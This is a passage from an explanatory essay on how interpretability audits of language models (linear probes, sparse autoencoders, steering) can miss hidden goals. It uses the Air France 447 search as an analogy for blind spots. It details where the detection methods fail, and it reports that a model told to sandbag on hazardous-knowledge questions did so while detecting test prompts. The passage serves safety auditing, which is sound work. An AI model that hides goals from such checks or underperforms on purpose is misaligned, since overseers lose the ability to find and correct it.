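Their accounts differ on where the 0.8 came from. The 2014 paper cites survival data from earlier crashes. But Stone (2011), in *In Search of Air France Flight 447*, recalled that those data showed the beacons were highly reliable and very unlikely to both fail. The team still had doubts and drew a second map assuming that neither beacon had worked.

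Stone, Keller and colleagues (2011), in *Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, calculated that the searches up to 2010 had a combined 58% chance of finding the wreck, but only 29% if both of the plane's beacons were dead. Half of the searches' apparent thoroughness therefore depended on beacons that nobody could inspect. Tests at sea had shown only that the towed microphones worked. The sonar that later scanned the seabed was easier to trust because it picked up objects as small as oil drums.

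*Bayesian Search for Missing Aircraft* (Keller, 2015) reports that the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) chose to follow the map based on the assumption that the beacons had failed. The next search found the wreck within a week, in water that searchers had already covered with microphones.

Investigators recovered one of the beacons but never found the other. Stone and colleagues report that the recovered beacon produced no signal even when connected to a fully charged battery, and they conclude that both beacons probably failed. The BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) describes the signal as abnormal even with a new battery, but calls the test inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the crash. Nobody had recorded the raw sound from the microphones, so investigators couldn't check it later for a faint signal.

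### Keeping the instrument in the calculation

Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have calculated a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of wreck location and beacon condition. Stone (2014) added in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that this would have been better than giving the BEA two separate maps, and would also have estimated the probability that the beacons had failed.

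Suppose the ships passed over the right place. If the beacons shared the same fate, the ships could miss them in two ways: the beacons were dead, with probability 0.2, or they were working but unheard, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Given silence, the probability that they were dead is therefore 0.2/0.28, or 71%. With the team's mixture of independent and dependent failures, the probability that both were dead is 70%, and silence raises the probability that they shared the same fate from 75% to 91%.

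The location was unknown, however, so the full calculation has four combinations. The table assumes that the wreck was equally likely to lie inside or outside the water covered by the microphones, and that the beacons worked or failed together. The last column adds a hypothetical sonar search, with a 0.9 chance of detection, that covers all the other water and also finds nothing.

| Wreck and beacons | Before searching | After the silent beacon search | After sonar also fails elsewhere |
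|---|---|---|---|
| In covered water, beacons dead | 10% | 15.6% | 52.6% |
| In covered water, beacons working | 40% | 6.3% | 21.1% |
| Elsewhere, beacons dead | 10% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| Elsewhere, beacons working | 40% | 62.5% | 21.1% |

Hearing no beacons lowers the probability that the wreck is in the covered water from 50% to 22%, and raises the probability that the beacons are dead from 20% to 31%. After the sonar search also finds nothing, the covered water becomes the best place to look, at 74%, and the beacons are probably dead, at 58%. The sonar didn't test the beacons, but it made other locations less likely, so the best explanation for the silence changed from a wreck elsewhere to dead beacons.

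An average detection chance gives the same location probabilities as the table if the ships pass each location only once, but it gives the wrong ones if they pass twice. Stone and colleagues multiplied a location's miss chance by 0.23 for every search path that came within range. The BEA's reconstruction has the microphones passing the wreck twice, on 22 and 23 June 2009, and the depths it gives imply that both passes were within a horizontal distance of 1,730 metres. Under Stone and colleagues' rule, two passes leave a miss chance of 0.053. But a beacon that was dead on the first pass would still be dead on the second. If its condition is held fixed across both passes, with the same survival chances and weights, the miss chance is 0.167. The rule therefore gave the true location less than a third of the weight it should have had, relative to unsearched water.

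The remedy is to treat the instrument's condition as an unknown, alongside the target, and to average over it only after including every search that the same fault could have affected. For an auditor, this unknown would be whether the tool can detect the kind of goal the model might have.

An auditor learns less about a tool from searches that find nothing than the wreck hunters did. The aircraft had to be somewhere in the search zone, so each empty stretch of water made it more likely that the beacons had failed, whereas an auditor may find nothing because there is no hidden goal. Suppose the auditor's tool has the same weaknesses as the beacon search, with a 20% chance of being blind to the goal and a 10% chance of missing it otherwise. If the prior probability of a hidden goal is p = 0.10 and there are no false alarms, one clean sweep raises the probability that the tool is blind from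 20% to 21.6%, and further clean sweeps cannot raise it above 21.7%. To learn more, the auditor has to test the tool on something known to be there, as Tatsuno and Kisi did in their model by scattering dummy targets across the search area.

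## What do probes, sparse dictionaries and steering all take for granted?

Whether a search can detect a hidden goal depends on what the method assumes about how the model stores it. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering all assume that the concept has a direction in the model's activations. They also need suitable prompts, the right part of the network and someone who can recognise the result. If any of these shared requirements isn't met for a particular goal, all three methods will miss it.

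### What each method calculates

A linear probe computes a score:

w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word), w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B represents a prompt as a test. They wrote pairs of examples, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was being evaluated, and set w to the difference between the two groups' average activations. With six sets of pairs and 80 layers, they trained 480 probes and kept the best from each set. To classify a new prompt, they averaged the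 score over all its tokens. Each of these choices could hide a concept. The pairs may differ in the wrong respect, the concept may be clearer in another layer, and averaging dilutes a concept that is present at only one token.

A sparse autoencoder starts from a large collection of activations without labels. For each direction dᵢ in its dictionary it computes a strength,

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ),

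and then rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant

According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), training adjusts the weights and directions so that ĥ is close to h while few of the strengths are above zero, typically fewer than 1% for any input. Each strength is the score of a linear probe with negative values set to zero, so the two methods are more alike than their training suggests. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. Leaving out a concept that appears in one activation in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, so the trained dictionary may lack it.

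Steering replaces h with

h + αv,

where v is a direction and α sets how strongly to apply it. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, took v from a published sparse dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The direction tended to be active when a question named something the model knew little about. Adding it at high strength raised the share of such questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. An auditor using this method has to choose v, α, the layer and the tokens in advance, and then notice the relevant change.

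### Five shared conditions

A search by any of these methods can fail if one of five conditions does not hold.

| Condition | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is a direction | One weighted sum must separate examples with and without it | One direction, or a recognisable group, must stand for it | Adding v must change it, or change something that exposes it |
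| It is active on the prompts used | In the training examples and the audit prompts | In the dictionary's training text and the audit prompts | The audit prompts must give the behaviour a chance to appear |
| It is at the layer and token examined | Where the auditor reads h | Where the auditor trained and applies the dictionary | Where the auditor adds v |
| The searcher has a label, contrast pair or description that fits | Needed to train the probe | Needed to recognise the right direction afterwards | Needed to choose v |
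| Someone reads the output correctly | Sets a sensible threshold | Understands what each direction represents | Notices and interprets the change in behaviour |

Steering may have an advantage on the first condition. Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty rather than any particular planted behaviour. This could expose a goal that has no direction of its own, as long as honesty has a direction and the model can describe the goal.

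The second condition also applies to nonlinear methods, because no calculation on h can detect a goal that doesn't affect h on any prompt the auditor tries.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of layer and token. The best probe that Nguyen and colleagues trained came from layer 24 and scored 0.829, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another from layer 71, trained on different examples, scored 0.642. Che and Li found that setting a direction associated with refusing instructions to zero at one layer and token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45.

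A linear probe can miss a concept that has a direction if the probe's labels are wrong. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. The network already had a suitable direction, but the first probes used the wrong categories to find it. An auditor who describes a hidden goal in slightly the wrong terms could miss it in the same way and have no way of noticing.

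Sparse dictionaries commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 directions, so researchers use language models to describe each direction and other language models to grade the descriptions. Kim and colleagues built a tool that helps people check this process and sorts failures by cause. For instance, a description may omit the topic or tone that a direction's examples share, or two directions may divide one concept arbitrarily. The tool compares descriptions from several language models, but the team warns that agreement between them may reflect shared biases.

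These methods can also raise false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found apparent signs of social emotion. In a similar demonstration, a probe on a language model with random weights classified film reviews better than chance. An auditor can avoid such results by raising the detection threshold, but will then miss more real goals.

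If each of the five conditions fails for 5% of possible hidden goals, independently of the others, and any failure hides the goal from all three methods, the blind spot is c = 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With a prior of p = 0.10, no number of clean sweeps could then lower the probability of a hidden goal below about 2.5%. Reaching 99.9% confidence that no hidden goal is present, from the same prior, would require each condition to fail for no more than about one goal in 550.

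New prompts, another layer or a better description can correct some of these failures and make some missed goals detectable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which comes from limited data and random choices, from misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted form fits poorly. Repeated sweeps can reduce estimation error but not misspecification, such as assuming that a model represents a goal as a direction when it doesn't.

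### Does every concept have a direction?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks store concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues describe a weak version, which covers some of a network's concepts, and a strong version, which covers all of them. An auditor trying to detect a particular goal needs only that goal to have a direction. But treating searches that found nothing as near-proof that no hidden goal exists requires almost every possible goal to have one, which is close to the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It also concludes that directions approximate some concepts well enough to justify continued use of linear methods.

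The best-known counterexample is how language models represent the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in a circle. They called a feature irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. The weekday circle came close to meeting this definition. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also used such circles for calendar arithmetic.

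However, the circle lies in a flat plane, so linear methods can still find much of it. The team found it with a sparse autoencoder, by grouping dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) likewise describes how a dictionary can capture curved concepts in general through a group of directions that together span the curve. An auditor who inspects directions one at a time may see only fragments of the curve.

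A linear probe can also read some facts from the circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, or Saturday and Sunday from the rest, but no straight line in that plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. If a model behaved differently on those three days and represented the difference only by position on the circle, a linear probe would get some days wrong.

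*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) suggests that the weekday example is less continuous than it looks. In an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, moving activations slightly around the circle near a weekday had little effect on later layers, while equal moves between two weekdays had a much larger effect. Changing the time of day in a prompt shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. In ordinary text, the activations formed seven clusters with almost nothing in between. A probe can pick out separate clusters more easily than points on a continuous ring. Steering may be harder, because a push too weak to move an activation out of its cluster would change little, and an auditor could mistake this for evidence that the model has no hidden goal.

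Small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, show a clearer failure of linearity. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained them to repeat up to nine random symbols, then tried to replace one stored symbol with another by changing only the directions assigned to its position. This never worked in networks whose summary had 48 or 64 numbers, even though those networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. They stored each position at a different scale, so any single direction carried information about several positions. Replacements that accounted for the scale worked 83% of the time in the smaller network and 87% in the larger.

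With 1,024 numbers, the linear replacement worked every time, so the team found the non-linear solution only in networks with little room. This is somewhat reassuring for auditors of large models, although those models also have far more to store. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to recover them with a linear calculation, and proves that non-linear decoding can recover more than linear decoding. A model's later layers are non-linear, so they might be able to use a feature that a probe cannot read cleanly.

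*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that sparse autoencoders differ in how they assume concepts are arranged. Two common types, ReLU and JumpReLU, need a flat boundary between a concept and all the others. A third type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions, so it needs concepts to differ in angle and to occupy the same number of dimensions. The team tested them on artificial clusters of points using the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. ReLU and JumpReLU scored a perfect 1 on an easily separated cluster, but never above 0.5 on a cluster close to the origin, which no flat boundary could isolate.

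Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder that measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points, and it scored 1 on both clusters. Changing the type of dictionary can reveal concepts that another type misses. The experiment also shows that a concept can have a direction and still be hard to separate from its neighbours when it is weakly active.

### A concept that no single direction can show

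Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. Let x be 1 if the model says yes and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if its internal information favours yes and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that its activations are x·u + y·v, where u and v are two directions. The answer is a lie when exactly one of x and y is 1, a relation called exclusive-or (XOR).

| Says yes (x) | Information favours yes (y) | Activations | Lie? |
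|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | u | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | v | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | u + v | No |

No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. For any weights, the scores of the two honest cases add up to the same total as the scores of the two lies. A perfect probe would need both honest scores below the threshold and both lie scores above it, which would make the totals unequal. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% if they are equally common.

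Steering and sparse dictionaries fail on the same example. The average activation is (u + v)/2 for both the lies and the honest answers, so a steering vector made from the difference between the averages is zero, and adding it does nothing. A sparse autoencoder could recover both u and v, but correct descriptions of them would not mention lying, so the auditor would have to think of comparing u with v.

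A narrower label would solve the problem. A probe for "says yes when the information favours no" works perfectly because a flat boundary can separate any one of the four cases from the other three. A large dictionary might also give that case its own direction. The failure therefore depends on the auditor's choice of concept as well as the geometry.

*Compressed Computation* (2025), citing an observation by Marks, reports that real models often make an XOR linearly readable. Suppose a later layer adds a third direction, t, with strength s when x and y are both 1. A probe with weights of 1 on u, 1 on v and −2/s on t then computes x + y − 2xy. This equals 1 for every lie and 0 for every honest answer, so a linear probe can now read the non-linear concept. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* suggests that this readability might arise "by accident", as a side effect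 of other useful computation.

A weak trace may still be of little use. If u, v and t are at right angles and each carries random noise of size 0.1, the noise in the probe's score is about 0.24 when s = 1. When s = 0.1, the weight on t has to be −20 and the noise rises to 2.0, twice the gap between lies and honest answers. The training method also matters, because taking the difference between the group averages, as Nguyen and colleagues did for their probes, would pick out only t and misclassify one case in four, however strong the trace.

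Readable XORs can also mislead a probe for a simpler concept. If y is 0 in every training example, x and the XOR of x and y are identical, so the probe could learn either one. They give opposite answers when y is 1. In *Compressed Computation*'s toy network, reading the XOR required weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading x. Standard training penalises large weights, so it would usually favour x. This partly protects a probe that an auditor trains on one set of models and applies to another.

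### How much linear methods find

Linear methods have a long record of success. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for concepts including sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and the locations of places. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* comes closer to an audit because it probes for hidden concepts. Its probes worked on pooled activations from 20 models trained with different methods and data mixtures, even where translating the activations directly into the model's vocabulary did not reveal the concept.

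The size of the blind spot is hard to infer from these successes because researchers mostly tested concepts they could name and label, often with tools that can find only directions. Lee and colleagues count nearly forty papers that assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify such tools, and six that provide counterexamples. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset, so success with one concept does not establish that another is represented linearly.

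Models may be less likely to represent unfamiliar concepts linearly. Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose members often appear together in training text, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. They studied facts rather than goals, but if the pattern extends to goals, one that seldom came up in training would be harder for these tools to find than the concepts they have already found. Training pressure could also hide a goal from several tools at once.

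Another approach is to build the directions in during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) with Steerling-8B, a language model whose predictions pass partly through directions for named concepts from a library of more than 33,000. This gives an auditor a direction and a label for each concept in the library. A hidden goal outside the library could still affect the output through the unlabelled part of the model's representation.

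### When reading and steering come apart

A direction that reveals a concept may have little effect on behaviour. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and events and about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from the fifth layer on. But adding the difference between the groups' average activations made the model invent answers more often. Amplifying a sparse-dictionary direction for unfamiliar names by up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer.

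The team calculated the cosine of the angle between a direction that detected invented entities and one that caused refusals. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The result was 0.12, and it was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they compared. Unrelated directions in a space of that size would typically give about 0.02, so the two directions were related, but only weakly.

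For some behaviours, a single direction works for both detection and steering. In the same model, one direction detected whether the output would include unwanted formatting marks, and adding it removed the marks every time. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between separately constructed directions did not predict which behaviours would respond to steering, so an auditor cannot use that angle to tell in advance whether steering will work.

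*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer falsely. The study used a sparse dictionary to break the probe's direction into features. The features most aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with the features that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features in both groups reversed up to 27% of the true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe's whole direction reversed 18%, so the direction did affect the answers, but mostly not through the features that best matched it.

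*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar separation by tracing which parts of a network contribute to a probe's score and which to the output. Disabling parts that contributed only to the score made it fall sharply but rarely changed what the model wrote, while disabling parts that contributed only to the output changed the text every time and had little effect on the score.

Successful steering can also mislead. Che and Li raised refusals sharply by pushing the direction for unfamiliar names far beyond its usual range. When they set it to a high value that occurs on ordinary prompts, refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

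They also tried directions based on the average difference between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined to answer. Copying the value from the known-name question into the unknown-name one removed only 7% of that difference. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding figures were 27% and 61%. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same concept if one only adds directions and the other only removes them.

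Nguyen and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.3 70B while it was hiding an ability. Instructions to underperform had lowered its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with probes that detect whether a prompt looks like a test recovered less than 5% of the loss, while sparse-dictionary directions recovered up to 25%. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in real use recovered 83%. One dictionary direction that recovered about 22% had a label referring to Japanese emoticons and "cutesy" text. A change in behaviour can therefore show that a model is hiding something without showing what it is hiding.

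A probe may detect a goal that does not respond to steering, and steering may reveal a goal that a probe misses, so the two methods should not miss exactly the same goals. Using both therefore helps an auditor, but only with goals that meet the conditions both methods share.

In the earlier example with c = 0.20, one clean sweep left a 3.2% probability of a hidden goal. Suppose that sweep used a probe, and the auditor then tries steering, which misses 60% of the goals outside the blind spot, independently of the probe. If steering also finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.8%. Steering that caught every goal outside the blind spot would only lower it to the 2.2% floor. If the auditor makes the steering vector from the same examples used to train the probe, a bad label could make both methods fail together, and the small improvement from steering might disappear.

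## What does rerunning one method with new seeds, layers or data add?

Running a trained probe or sparse dictionary again on the same activations gives the same answer, so a repeat provides new evidence only if the auditor changes something. The simplest thing to change is the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights for training. The auditor can also change the dictionary size, the layer, or the training text.

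A chance miss happens when the method can find the goal but a particular run doesn't, because of its starting weights or the examples it sampled. If half of all seeds would find a goal, five runs with new seeds would all miss it only about 3% of the time. A method miss happens when no seed would find the goal, for example because the goal isn't represented as a direction in the model's activations. New seeds reduce only chance misses, and the goals that no seed can find make up the blind spot, c.

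Researchers have mostly measured this variation by comparing dictionary features or scores on classification tasks. They were not searching for hidden goals, so applying their results to an audit is an inference.

### New seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M. The autoencoders received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 features, where a feature is a direction the autoencoder learns together with the weights that detect it. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the directions and the detecting weights. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Two larger autoencoders for Llama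 3 8B shared only 30%.

Earlier work, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), suggested that the seed made little difference. Paulo and Belrose note that the dictionaries in that work were smaller and used ReLU. They also found ReLU dictionaries more stable than the newer TopK type.

They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. About 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight, so a ninth run still added about 11,500 new features, compared with about 19,000 for the second. The decline fitted a curve that levels off above zero. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An auditor who inspects a single dictionary could therefore miss an interpretable feature by chance.

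Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. About 8% of features were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

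If each run has about 1,600 unstable features, and each appears in at most one run in 20, there are at least 32,000 unstable features in total, twice as many features as one dictionary holds. New seeds could therefore keep producing unfamiliar features for many runs.

But unfamiliar features don't necessarily represent new concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, taken together, occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Different seeds seem to produce different axes for the same region, just as a field can be mapped with north–south and east–west axes or with another pair.

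The team reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and matched the true ones poorly. If a model stored a hidden goal in this way, each new seed might produce a different mixture of the goal and its neighbours, and it's possible that no run would isolate the goal. Because the runs would vary widely, the auditor could mistake a method miss for a chance miss.

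The type of dictionary also affects how much a second run adds. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for three types with similar numbers of active features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces.

| Dictionary type | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
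| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU looks the most reliable because its features change least between runs, but this also means that another run adds the fewest new features. Its stable list of features is not more complete, since ReLU reproduces the activations least well.

### Larger dictionaries, other layers and new data

Changing the size of the dictionary can reveal features that a new seed would not. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. In the second smallest, 657 of the 1,536 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest. Adding unmatched features to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstruction, which suggests that they carried information it lacked. Doubling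 the dictionary helped less as it grew, reducing reconstruction error by 18% the first time and by 6% the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 features.

A larger dictionary, however, can combine concepts that a smaller one keeps separate. Training rewards using few features at a time, so a dictionary with enough capacity may replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square". Leask and colleagues found that they could break down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. An auditor who switches to a larger dictionary may gain a rare concept but lose a general one, so it makes sense to keep both dictionaries.

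The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a full version trained on 500 million. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the full version rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction, a standard test, was already close to the full version at 5 million, so a dictionary can score well on it and still lack most of the features that more data would produce.

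The choice of training text can determine whether a dictionary finds a safety-relevant concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports an experiment on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model with a known direction for refusing requests. Dictionaries trained on web text could not rebuild that direction from a few interpretable features. Dictionaries trained on chat data did better and also provided more useful features for steering. New seeds on the same web text would probably not have helped, because the text itself was the problem. The researchers could guess which text would activate the concept because they knew what it was, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has to guess without that knowledge.

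Sometimes the dictionary is adequate but its labels aren't. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders had steered models poorly. They kept the published dictionaries but labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange forum posts. Steering then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model, but less well than prompting. The earlier poor results were partly due to picking the wrong features.

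There is less evidence on layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-2 features with a match in the next layer were usually stable across seeds. An auditor who searches the next layer will therefore tend to find features that they would also have found with a new seed. A more distant layer may help more, since Nguyen and colleagues' probes for test awareness scored very differently at layers 24 and 71.

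Public collections of dictionaries may also vary less than they appear to. Gemma Scope is a large set of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, and its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in it started from the same seed. An auditor who used the whole collection would cover many layers and sizes but only one seed.

### Pooling several dictionaries

If each dictionary is incomplete, an auditor could combine several. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two ways. In bagging, they trained eight dictionaries with different seeds and averaged their reconstructions. In boosting, they trained each new dictionary on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. They compared both with a single dictionary that had as many features as all eight together.

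On Gemma 2 2B, the single large dictionary explained 94.8% of the variance, compared with 97.4% for bagging and 99.5% for boosting. On two smaller models, bagging did worse than the large dictionary. Most measures had begun to level off by the eighth dictionary.

Better reconstruction brought little improvement in finding concepts. Gadgil and colleagues used the single best feature from each system to classify product reviews, computer code, news articles and parliamentary documents. The better of the two ensembles beat the large dictionary by 0.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and the margins of error overlapped on all four tasks. The eight dictionaries in each ensemble also had the same design and training data, so they shared the assumptions that cause method misses. The team left mixing designs to future work.

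Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features that reappeared most often across runs. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. This selection helps avoid accidental features, but it may discard the ones an auditor needs to find a rare goal. Keeping every feature is laborious because nine dictionaries of the size Paulo and Belrose used contain almost 300,000 features to describe and check.

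### Do sparse-autoencoder probes add to ordinary probes?

The number of new features matters less to an auditor than whether they improve detection. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they trained five ordinary types of classifier, chose the best using validation data, and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated the process, adding probes trained on sparse-dictionary features to the options.

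The selection process chose a sparse-autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding these probes also brought no average gain when training data was scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. When the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, these probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but 0.64 after the team translated the text into French.

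The team also showed how an unfair comparison can make a second method look useful. The sparse-autoencoder probes beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. They won on 19.6% when they used every token and the ordinary probes still used only the last, and on 8.7% when both could use every token.

A single dictionary feature did help in one case, where a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels. The feature classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. This matters for audits because an auditor's description of a hidden goal may also be wrong.

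Every task in the study came with labelled examples, but the main attraction of a sparse autoencoder is that it can search without them. The results are therefore strong evidence that sparse autoencoder features add little when an auditor can train a probe for a named concept, but much weaker evidence about goals that nobody has thought to name.

Ordinary probes vary between runs too. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained sparse probes, which use only a few of the available inputs, to detect when Gemma 3 4B was giving false answers. The probes selected between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons, depending on the set of questions. The team refitted each probe on five random resamples of its training data. On average, two refits shared only 45% to 69% of the neurons that either one selected.

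This happened because many neurons carried nearly the same information. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with a neuron the probe had not selected. Detection still beat chance on all three sets of questions, with scores from 0.63 to 0.97. Two probes can therefore read the same signal from different neurons, and if they do, they would probably miss many of the same false answers.

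### What disagreement between runs can show

Rerunning has some value because disagreement between seeds shows that at least one run is incomplete. But this disagreement doesn't show that many runs together would find everything. Every feature in every dictionary is still a direction that was active somewhere in the training text, so adding more features doesn't help with a concept that breaks the linearity assumption. Agreement between runs doesn't prove completeness either, because runs that miss the same things would still agree about everything else.

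To know how much a second run is worth, an auditor needs to know how often two runs reach different verdicts about a goal that is present. Let D be the probability that one run finds the goal and the other misses it. Each run misses with probability m, and by symmetry it is the only one to miss with probability D/2, so

P(both miss) = m − D/2.

If each run misses 30% of hidden goals (m = 0.30), two independent runs would disagree on 42% of them and both miss 9%. If the runs disagreed on only about 10%, both would miss 25%. With a prior of p = 0.10, a second search that found nothing would then lower the probability of a hidden goal from 3.2% to only 2.7%, compared with 0.99% if the runs were independent. The disagreement rate, D, can't be inferred from the overlap between two dictionaries. Runs that share only 42% of their features could still give the same result on almost every goal, as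 sparse probes can when they pick different neurons carrying the same signal.

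## When does a second, different method beat a repeat of the first?

Rerunning a method can find goals it missed by chance, but not goals it can't detect. An auditor with time for a second sweep could instead use a different method, which might find some of those undetectable by the first, or might miss the same goals and add almost nothing. Software engineers have studied this choice since the 1980s, first for programs that separate teams write to the same specification, and later for methods of finding faults in a single program.

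### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes ask several teams to write the same program, run all the versions and take a majority vote. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

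Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch one-off mistakes more easily, leaving the ones that programmers share.

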